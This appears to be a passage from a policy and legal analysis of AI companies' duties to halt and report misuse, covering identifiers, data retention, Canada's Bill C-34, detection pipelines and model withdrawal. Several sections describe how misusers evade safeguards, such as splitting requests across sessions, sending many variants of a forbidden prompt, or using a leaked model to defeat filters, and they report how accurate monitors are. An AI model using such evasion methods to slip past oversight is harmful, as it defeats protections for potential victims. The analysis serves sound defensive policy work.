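OpenAI's partial solution is a safety identifier, a code that the deployer attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. The deployer should hash the user's email address or username (turn it into a scrambled string) so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. For visitors who have not logged in, the deployer can send a session code instead, according to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*. Sometimes requests pass through another company, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a deployer can send such codes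 through Vercel's gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends these identifiers but does not require them. They let OpenAI block an individual user's identifier when it is highly confident that the user has broken its policies, though it currently cannot unblock one. It tells the deployer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If risky requests keep coming from a business, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, stops the whole organisation's access. Under the rules for suspicious hacking activity in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that sends no identifiers may temporarily lose access for all its users. In the tutor's case, one pupil's activity could cut off homework help for thousands of pupils.

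Contracts can settle some of this in advance. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommended that developers of the most capable models agree with downstream users on the restrictions developers may impose in an emergency. They also wanted fallback arrangements, because customers may come to depend on a model. In one of their imagined cases, a developer discovers misuse and limits how many requests customers can send, but exempts emergency services and other critical customers that it has approved beforehand.

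OpenAI also leaves deployers to trace abuse to individuals, and its *Build with child safety in mind* advises them to link every upload to a user. But a contract binds only the businesses that sign it. If the tutoring firm ignores an alert, OpenAI can end its access, though that does not give the police the pupil's name. People at the school ordinarily cannot enforce a contract they are not party to.

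They could still sue in tort. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates expects plaintiffs to test claims against both the model's developer and the business that brands and deploys the system. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, expects defendants to try to shift liability to companies above or below them in the supply chain by arguing that they lacked control or had no direct relationship with the plaintiff. OpenAI could say that it did not know who the pupil was, and the tutoring firm could say that it never saw OpenAI's flag.

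A statute could close that gap by dividing the work. The developer would have to alert the deployer promptly and identify the account as precisely as it can. The deployer would have to match the alert to a person and decide whether to refer the case to the police. If the deployer did not answer, or was itself the suspect, the developer would have to report what it had to the authorities.

### When the developer keeps no data

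Some business customers buy zero data retention, under which the developer discards their prompts and the model's answers after processing each request. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it leaves the developer without the history it needs to detect some misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, although some serious risks may appear only across several.

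Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through, while each request may look unremarkable on its own. From 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, therefore kept prompts and answers for 30 days when businesses used its most capable models, even if they had arranged for zero retention on its other models.

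The rule lasted less than three months in that form. Businesses objected that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information, and in September Anthropic began to withdraw it, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Customers not yet eligible for the new arrangement must still accept retention.

Anthropic's replacement lets customers keep the records that its misuse detectors need in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. When the detectors flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI is testing a system that also looks for patterns across interactions but sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention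 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

A report duty for these services would have to require alerting the customer, with a separate route for cases in which the customer is the suspect. A bank, for example, is well placed to investigate an employee who is misusing a model, because it has the logs, knows who was using the model and can call the police. But if the customer is a front company for a hacking group, an alert that goes only to the customer warns the culprits. OpenAI's signal at least reaches someone outside the customer's organization, although a bare signal would give the police little to work with.

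A halt duty is easier to apply, because a developer can refuse a request without storing it. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, its systems can already block individual suspicious requests from customers with zero retention, and can limit access for a user or a whole organisation after repeated ones.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, people can copy the model to their own computers, run it, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer sees none of these users' conversations and cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and his co-authors exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss would be "largely unenforceable".

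The publisher may still hear of misuse from a victim, a researcher or the police, and could pass that on. It could also take down its own download page, which slows new users but doesn't affect existing copies. Whoever runs the model for others, such as a deployer with a public website, is best placed to act. The cloud host may also have some power if the misuser rents computers, but no company can halt the misuse if the misuser owns them.

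| Relationship | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can report | Who is best placed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account with history | Past and present conversations, account details | The account | A user, with the account details and the chats | Developer |
| Companion chatbot | The same if it runs the service; otherwise the requests it receives | The account, or the operator's access to the model | An identified user, or an alert to the operator | Operator of the companion |
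| Anonymous session | The current conversation, usually a network address | The session, until the user returns | The conversation and perhaps the address | Developer, during the session |
| API customer with its own users | Requests, sometimes with a coded identifier | One coded user, or the whole customer | Suspicious requests, usually without a name | Deployer, after an alert from the developer |
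| Business customer, no retention | Each request during processing; perhaps a later signal | A request, a coded user or the customer | Little beyond the signal and the customer's name | Customer, unless it is the suspect |
| Open weights | Nothing after download | New downloads from its own page | Only what others tell it | Whoever runs the model |

### The definition in Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act uses the idea of a relationship to decide which services to regulate. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an AI system is a "chatbot service" only if it meets all of these conditions:

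- It communicates over the internet.
- The public in Canada can reach it through a website or an application.
- It converses in natural language and gives adaptive, human-like responses.
- People can use it, over multiple interactions or sessions, "to simulate a sustained human-like relationship".
- Neither its developer nor its operator has fully determined its responses in advance.

The relationship may resemble friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support. The bill excludes systems that serve only a purpose listed in regulations, which the government has yet to write. It also covers a service only if its number of users passes a threshold that the cabinet will set, or if the cabinet finds it risky enough to designate anyway.

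Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose. He concludes that it covers every general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier sessions, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The government's briefing material described the target just as broadly, as public-facing chatbots "that can mimic human-like relationships" (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*).

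The definition's breadth is an advantage in dealing with misuse. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used a general-purpose assistant, which a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered. But the definition does not depend on a user's actual relationship with the service. The bill would give the operator the same duty to someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe as to someone who has confided in it for a year. If either expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The bill leaves police referrals to guidelines.

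The bill exempts the private messaging features of social media from its duties, but not chatbots, although many users would regard conversations on both as private.

The bill is less clear about businesses in a chain. The duties fall on the "operator", which the bill defines as a person that "through any means, operates a regulated service". In the tutor example, that looks like the tutoring firm, because the public uses its application. OpenAI might escape the duties for that application even though its model writes every reply, and the firm might escape them too if it has few users or if the regulations exclude educational tools. Mehta (2026), in *Who controls the chatbot?*, likewise finds that the answer depends on how the service is built. A bank's internal assistant and a model that someone runs offline at home would both fall outside the definition because the public cannot reach them.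 A business that put that same home model on a public website could become an operator.

Parliament may still change these terms. In early December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Warning after the sale

Manufacturers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, when they learned of a danger after a product had left their hands. Section 10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned. That depends on four conditions, all of which the injured party must show:

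1. The seller knows that the product could do serious harm to people or property, or ought to have realised it.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk.
3. The seller can get an effective warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire considered a chain of businesses much like the one behind the homework tutor. Textron made a golf cart and sold it to a dealer, which leased it to a racetrack, where Roderick Jenks fell off the back in 2006 and was seriously injured. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its carts. The court let the plaintiffs present their case for a continuing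 duty to warn. The plaintiffs had evidence that Textron knew which dealer owned the cart and so could easily find out whom to warn.

If courts treat AI models as products, a classification OpenAI disputes, section 10 would apply most naturally to flaws in the model. For example, all four of section 10's conditions could be met if a developer discovers a phrasing that makes its model give instructions for a weapon. The developer knows which businesses use the model through its API and can write to them the same day, and those businesses can install a filter.

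The section is a poor basis for reporting an individual misuser, because that person already knows about the danger and the developer may not know who the victim will be. The section also doesn't create a duty to halt. Section 11 of the same Restatement generally makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller has begun one and carried it out carelessly.

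Open-weight publishers would often fail the second and third conditions, because they do not know who has the model. They could post a public notice, but describing how to defeat the safeguards would help attackers as well as careful deployers. A publisher that requires registration before download would be easier to hold liable than one that does not.

### The incentive to know less

That last result illustrates a general objection. If a company's duties grow with its knowledge and control, it can reduce those duties by deleting histories, selling only through deployers or publishing its weights. The companies that still monitor users would then bear most of the legal risk, and misusers would move to services that do not. Anthropic's retreat on retention shows that some customers already prefer a developer that knows less, though they wanted to protect sensitive information, not to help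 anyone escape liability.

One possible reply draws on Smith's argument that uncertainty about liability could drive companies to seek more information and control. This is plausible for consumer chatbots, because people like an assistant that remembers them and a company that detects problems early can limit its losses. The argument is less convincing when the customer is a bank that will buy a model only if the developer cannot read files belonging to the bank's clients.

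Lior expects courts to see through deliberate ignorance, and they might if a chatbot company switched off its detectors after a run of violent incidents. But a developer that offers zero retention because a hospital needs it has a legitimate reason for not knowing, and a court would find it much harder to call that wilful blindness.

It would be better to base halt duties on what a company can do, regardless of how much it has chosen to learn about its users. Bill C-34's duty to interrupt a conversation works this way. Software has to read each message as it arrives, but the operator doesn't need the user's name or history, so it could not avoid the duty by deleting them. For report duties, a legislature could allow services that let the company see little of what customers do only where the customer has proved its identity and has staff to investigate alerts. Developers already have some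 power to insist on these conditions. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

A duty triggered by later misuse does not work for open weights, because a publisher that has given up control of a model has nothing left to halt and little to report. The law can impose obligations before publication, such as testing what the model would let a malicious user do, and can hold a publisher responsible for releasing a model that was foreseeably dangerous. Such rules would sacrifice some of the benefits of open weights, which let people study a model and keep their data away from its developer. They would also fall outside a halt-and-report law, because they would have to apply before anyone had detected misuse.

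## How misuse is detected, and how certain a company must be before it acts

OpenAI and Anthropic search for misuse in stages. Software screens conversations as they happen, other software looks for patterns in an account, and people read the small fraction that the software flags. Each stage gives the company better evidence about fewer users. A legal duty therefore applies earlier in this process if less evidence is needed to trigger it.

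### From an automated flag to an investigation

Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspect, do the first screening. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company runs several at once, each a version of Claude set up to spot one kind of violation. They can act before anyone at the company has seen the conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, for example, Anthropic's system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few kinds of cases, stop Claude from answering. OpenAI also uses classifiers, along with blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

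A program that judges each conversation separately will miss harm that arises only when several conversations are combined. *Magnet* (2026), which tested detectors on 336 scenarios, gives the example of an attacker who asks for a login form in one session and for code that sends email in another. Both are ordinary programming requests, but together they supply much of what a password thief needs.

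Companies therefore look at whole accounts too. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described Anthropic's method in February 2025. A model summarizes each interaction, then combines hundreds of summaries into a report on one user, with citations so that a human reviewer can check the originals. This can expose a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, even if each click looks like software testing. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though nobody had told it to look for them. Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues called the reports on whole accounts highly reliable but gave no figure for their accuracy.

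OpenAI does something similar for violence and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In tests where the danger emerged over several conversations, the changes improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the rates it started from, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases ChatGPT still gets wrong. The tests also measured ChatGPT's replies and did not check whether anyone at OpenAI learned about the user.

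Human reviewers at OpenAI then read the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for in-depth investigation, where staff score the risk against structured criteria. For suspected hacking, Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with normal use, check their records against outside reports of attacks, and watch hacker forums.

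Some evidence of misuse comes from outside the company. Anthropic pays contractors to monitor public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and ways around its safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to track serious incidents through the media and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Tips matter because a company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that attackers seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several models. A tip can also bring better evidence than anything in a chat, such as computer logs from a hospital reporting a break-in.

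A recent case in Florida went through most of these stages. According to an arrest report described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, a user told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and its reviewers decided to tell the police, who arrested her. She says the chats were a diary. Prosecutors have charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism.

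### When a company knows something

Until a reviewer reads a flagged conversation, the company has only an automated score in a database. The law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, but it is unsettled whether this extends to information that only an AI company's software has recorded. If it does not, a company could delay being treated as knowing about misuse by leaving flags unread. A statute could prevent this by treating the company as knowing what a conversation contains once a reviewer has read it or a fixed time has passed since a serious flag, whichever comes first.

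After the review, the company knows what the user wrote and whether it broke the rules. An in-depth investigation can then improve the company's estimate of what the user will do, but the estimate will still be uncertain.

American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, whether or not harm is imminent (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*). This actual-knowledge trigger works because the image is itself evidence of a crime, and a computer can often recognise it with little human judgement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 such reports for the first half of 2026. About 84% of them came from matches with known images, and no equivalent database exists for plans to attack a school.

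Cyberattacks fall in between. If the model itself ran the commands, the company has a record of what happened and can know that someone broke into a system, but it may still have to find out whether the system's owner had given permission.

### What each trigger would catch

The reach of an actual-knowledge trigger depends on what the company has to know, as at Tumbler Ridge. If it only has to know that a user broke the rules, the trigger covers a great many people, but if it has to know of a real plan, it could almost always deny that it did.

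Reasonable grounds to suspect is a lower test that Canadian courts have long applied. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), a case about a police search for drugs, the Supreme Court of Canada explained that reasonable suspicion requires a reasonable possibility of crime rather than a probability, and that it must have an objective basis. A reviewer's unease would therefore not be enough unless facts in the conversation supported it.

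OpenAI's former standard for referring users to the police, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, excluded users who threatened only themselves. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations* quotes the company as saying in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

The table applies each test to two real accounts and two imagined ones. Its entries are judgements, because the Tumbler Ridge logs are not yet public and no court has tried the Florida case.

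| Trigger | Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | Florida "diary", September 2026 | Hacker using the model to break into a hospital | Novelist plotting a massacre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge of a breach of the rules | Caught | Caught | Caught | Wrongly caught if the scenes break the rules |
| Actual knowledge of a real plan | Probably missed | Probably missed, since she may not have meant it | Caught once the logs show the break-in | Rightly ignored |
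| Reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm | Probably caught | Caught | Caught early | Sometimes wrongly caught |
| Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm | Missed | Probably caught, since she named a target and mentioned a gun | Missed unless patients are in danger | Usually ignored |

OpenAI's former standard would protect the novelist well, but it misses people who are preparing slowly. It also misses most cyberattacks, because stolen data and frozen computers do not usually injure anyone. A halt-and-report law that covers hacking would therefore need a test that does not depend on physical harm.

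Cheon and colleagues suggest a way to narrow the gap for slow preparation. They would normally require an imminent danger to an identifiable target, but would make an exception when the conversation shows concrete preparation, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location. Someone at the company would first have to confirm that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. This rule is better than imminence alone because a ban does not stop someone who already has a gun but has not chosen a date. It would still miss a user who prepares elsewhere and tells the chatbot only about violent fantasies.

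The companies' current policies don't make clear who would be reported to the police. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies. Only OpenAI limited police referrals to imminent risks to life or safety, and that limit holds only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy, which also allows disclosure to protect property. The policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft refer to the company's good-faith belief, which tests whether the company is honest more than whether it is right. None of the six disclosed which facts determine whether it makes a referral.

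### Why most referrals could be wrong

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

1. A service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are dangerous.
2. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous users, which is 99 people. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 100,000 people.
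3. Reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases, about 89 people. They also wrongly pass 5% of the false ones, about 5,000 people.
4. The company refers about 5,089 users to the police, and about 1.75% of them are dangerous.

Statisticians call that last share the positive predictive value, or PPV. The formula is:

PPV = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all users who are dangerous, 0.000001. The share of dangerous users who get through both stages to a referral is s, which is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. The same share for harmless users is f, which is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. Because f is about 50 times as large as p, false referrals would far outnumber true ones even if s were 1. To improve its referrals, a company would have to make fewer mistakes about harmless users, since catching the last 1% of dangerous users would barely help. For half of the referrals to be right, its reviewers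 could pass on only about 90 of the 100,000 false flags.

The process starts with users who each have a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous and narrows them to a group in which the chance is about one in 57. A legislature or court would have to decide whether that amounts to a reasonable possibility, and the answer should depend on what happens next. Sending armed officers to 57 homes to find one dangerous person is hard to defend, but having a trained threat assessor review 57 files is defensible.

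Detection works better for cyber misuse because reviewers can check their suspicions. They can read a log of what the model did and ask the apparent victim whether its systems show a break-in. Suppose these checks cut the share of false flags that get past reviewers from 5% to 0.05%, and everything else stays the same.

| Illustrative case | Dangerous users | False flags that reviewers pass | True referrals | False referrals | PPV |
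|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned violence | 100 | 5% | 89 | 5,000 | 1.75% |
| Cyberattack, checked against logs and victims' systems | 100 | 0.05% | 89 | 50 | 64% |
| The same, with ten times as many attackers | 1,000 | 0.05% | 891 | 50 | 95% |

Similar evidence may exist about a user planning violence, such as a record of threats or a recent gun purchase. But the police or a doctor usually has that evidence, so the company must decide whether to refer the user before anyone can check it. This is a good reason to use a lower trigger for cyberattacks than for violence.

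### How accurate detection is now

The classifier in the example is better than the detectors in recent studies. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a program that looks for users who try to break down a model's safeguards over several messages. It caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. About four in five of its flags were right, but only because attacks made up more than 5% of the test. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

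*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a scam detector that missed only two scams and raised four false alarms in 150 harmless conversations. At that false alarm rate, screening 100 million harmless users would produce about 2.7 million flags.

Detectors are less accurate on real traffic. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) looked for people abusing chatbots, a different problem from violence but one that involves similar tools. Flags were correct 8.1% of the time when only a moderation system flagged a message, 39.5% when only a list of key phrases did, and 35% when both did. A second detector's agreement therefore did not make a flag more reliable than one from the phrase list alone. Two programs can misread an ambiguous message in the same way, and a human reviewer may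 too.

That makes the 5% error rate for reviewers look optimistic, since the harmless users who reach them are the ones who seem dangerous. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and had several people label 225 of them. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People agree more on easier material. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), pairs of human moderators agreed on whether a post was rude 83% to 92% of the time, and language models did about as well. But they were judging single posts and didn't have to predict what the writer would do next.

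The most careful tests have used long conversations about mental health. *K-Bench* (2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 multi-turn cases involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, drug misuse or no risk. Another model graded the replies and matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items compared. The leading models scored above 95 on the combined measure of handling risk. Longer reasoning did not improve performance on average.

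Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, found much worse results when users mentioned their troubles in passing. In their tests from June and July 2026, a scripted user asked for help with everyday tasks such as cooking or replying to a friend. The user also gave five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the 21st message or one at a time across the conversation. Each problem had a mild, medium and severe version, for nine scenarios in total. Experienced mental-health support workers decided how strongly a good assistant should respond to each scenario, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside. The researchers collected more than 7,400 conversations with six models and used another model to grade the replies. One researcher also graded a sample of 80, and those grades closely matched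 the model's.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The last column matters most for detection. GPT-5.5 almost never responded as strongly as the support workers wanted, but it detected enough distress to suggest help in 71% of the conversations. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge the user's distress in 57% of the conversations where the signs were spread out, compared with 1% where they appeared together. The support workers expected nearly the same response in both cases.

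These numbers do not directly measure how many violent users a company would miss. Peart and colleagues studied distress, not planned attacks, and tested the models with reasoning turned off and without the separate classifiers, memory and account summaries that companies add to their own products. But real users may talk to a chatbot for months, so a test with five signs in 21 messages could be easier than the real task. The study gives good reason to doubt safety claims that rest on explicit statements.

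Experts also miss danger. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services. At the last contact, clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Some of those judgements may have been correct at the time, because a person can be at low immediate risk and still die months later. This is another weakness of any test that depends on imminence.

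No comparable figures exist for the people who review chats at AI companies. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but this doesn't show how often bans are mistaken, because most banned users never appealed and the total includes bans under rules unrelated to serious harm, such as limits on which countries Anthropic serves.

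### Fiction, research and dialect

Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told TechCentral.ie that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder or a scientist studying dangerous pathogens from a person planning a crime. He thinks a company can identify a credible threat only from behaviour across several sessions.

An exemption for fiction would be easy to abuse, since anyone can call a plan a story. Reviewers should look for details that the stated purpose does not explain. A convincing scene of a shooting in a shopping mall, for example, does not require the opening hours of the mall nearest the author's home. Scientists and security testers can often dispel suspicion by proving who they are and what they have permission to do. Novelists have no such credentials, so some innocent writers will still look suspicious. A company should therefore be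 slower to report a user based on a story alone.

Errors also affect some groups more than others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises evidence that systems for detecting harmful content flag African American English disproportionately, even when the text does not mention race. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five dialects of English. One filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. Misspellings did not explain the effect, and the gap for Indian English was close to zero. One filter was slightly more likely to miss harmful prompts when they were written in dialect.

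The base-rate example shows why this bias would matter for police referrals, which these studies did not test. Suppose a dialect group has 10 million harmless users and the classifier flags 0.2% of them instead of 0.1%. If reviewers still approve 5% of the false flags, the company wrongly refers 1,000 people from the group instead of 500. When 98% of all referrals are false, the classifier's mistakes largely determine whom the police visit. A company therefore needs to measure false positives separately for different groups, because overall accuracy could be very high while one group received twice its share of police visits.

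### Whether a company should have to look

A company that must report only the misuse it actually knows about has an incentive to know less. The American law on child sexual abuse material leaves that incentive in place. It requires services to report the material they find, but expressly does not require them to monitor users or search for it. OpenAI and Anthropic search voluntarily, but a competitor could lawfully do less.

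The doctrine of wilful blindness closes part of this gap by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company could meet both conditions if it told its staff to stop opening flags marked "planned attack". It probably would not meet them just by never building a classifier, because it may then have no belief about any particular user, so the doctrine is a weak substitute for a duty to look for misuse.

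Some states have gone further on self-harm. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies that build companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services, Peart and colleagues report. Wrigley and Hanson, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, object that many such laws require "evidence-based methods" although no method is widely accepted outside clinics. They also warn that companies may have to infer sensitive facts about users' health, which can conflict with privacy laws that limit data collection. They recommend clearer standards, review by people as well as software, and a safe harbour for companies.

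A duty to look for violence would be more dangerous to users, because a false alarm could bring in the police instead of a helpline. Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer quoted by TechCentral.ie, argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could also violate constitutional rights.

There is still a good case for some duty, because without one, careful companies bear costs and legal risks that careless ones avoid. A legislature could start by requiring companies to review serious flags from their existing systems within a fixed time, which would require no new scanning. It could then require large consumer services to run reasonable detection for a short list of grave harms, with exceptions for services that deliberately keep little data about verified business customers.

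Such a law should judge a company by its methods, not by whether it caught every attacker. O'Leary promised Canada that OpenAI would periodically reassess the violence thresholds in its automated systems, but outsiders cannot tell from that promise how well the systems work. A regulator could have testers hold realistic conversations with the service, some dangerous and some dark but harmless. The warning signs would be stated outright in some conversations and spread over weeks in others. The company would then have to publish how many dangerous conversations it missed and how many harmless ones its reviewers would have sent to the police.

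## Suspending access after misuse is found

Once a company has confirmed misuse, it has to decide how much of its service to stop. It can block a single reply, suspend one customer or shut off the model for everyone. A wider halt is harder for the misuser to get around, but it cuts off more people who have done nothing wrong.

### From one conversation to a whole model

The mildest halt interrupts a conversation. The chatbot refuses to continue and may show a crisis line number, but the user keeps the account and can try again a minute later. Because a mistake does little harm to an innocent user, software can do this without waiting for a human reviewer.

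Suspending the account stops all of the user's conversations. Suspension works only if the company recognises the same person when they come back, which OpenAI failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

A company can also limit a feature, either for one user or for everybody. For example, it could stop a suspected hacker's account from running code or browsing the web but let it keep using chat. Removing the feature for everybody inconveniences honest users, but it also blocks people misusing it whom the company has not yet found.

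If the misuse comes through a deployer, the developer can revoke the deployer's key, the secret code its software uses to reach the model. This makes sense if the deployer is the culprit or keeps ignoring warnings. Otherwise, the developer should block only the individual user's identifier.

The widest halt is to withdraw the model, so that nobody can use it.

### Deployment corrections

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues called such measures "deployment corrections" and set out a procedure for using them. They sorted the measures into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, restricting what it can do, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. A developer can combine them to suit the danger. For example, it can filter out answers about weapon designs, since a single answer could be disastrous, and cap requests to limit disinformation,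 which does more harm as its volume grows.

Even a shutdown can vary in severity. A developer can take the model off the market, keep it off until independent reviewers approve its return, cut the power to the machines that run it, or destroy it.

The procedure has four stages, which O'Brien and colleagues adapted from an American government guide to handling computer security incidents:

1. Preparation. The developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, decides in advance what will trigger a restriction, and names the people who can order one. It also arranges substitutes for customers who could not safely lose the model.
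2. Monitoring and analysis. Staff keep testing the released model and watch how people use it. They also follow news reports and outside intelligence, and pass serious cases to whoever can order a restriction.
3. Execution. The developer applies the restriction, alerts the authorities and its customers, and moves dependent customers to the substitutes.
4. Recovery and follow-up. The developer finds the cause, repairs the fault, checks the repair and restores the service. It then revises its plans.

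One of their hypothetical cases shows why the preparation matters. Attackers use a rival's leaked model to invent prompts that defeat the filters on a company's best model, and they begin to get instructions for making airborne rabies. The company's software bans the users it catches, but too many get through. The company considers limiting access to approved customers, but realises that attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. It shuts the model down for everyone and moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators. It restores the model only after training its defences against the leaked one and testing the result. If it had not arranged those substitutes beforehand, it would have had to choose between spreading the rabies instructions and cutting off customers such as an emergency service with no backup.

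Developers now use many of these tools, though not necessarily because of the 2023 paper. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block risky requests to the Fable 5 model and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it trusts.

The industry still lacks the common approach that O'Brien and colleagues recommended. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no agreed method for judging the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It had begun drafting such a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

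O'Brien and colleagues also worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as customers built products on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers could depend on either. A company that withdraws a model today may lose the customers who built on it to a less careful competitor. This is a strong argument for a legal duty, because the developer bears much of the cost of withdrawing a model, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it stays available.

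### What existing and proposed laws require

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Article 14 | The provider discovers illegal content or illegal use | Stop and correct the content, or act against the user; report either | In force since August 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider has reason to think a high-risk system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
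| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer has reason to think that proper use of a high-risk system may be dangerous | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A request from the European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Applies since August 2026 |
| Canada, Bill C-34, section 51 | A user expresses an intention to kill, seriously injure or self-harm, or suicidal thoughts | Interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service | Before Parliament |
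| California, SB 1047 | None, because the duty began before training | Be able to shut the model down completely | Vetoed in September 2024 |

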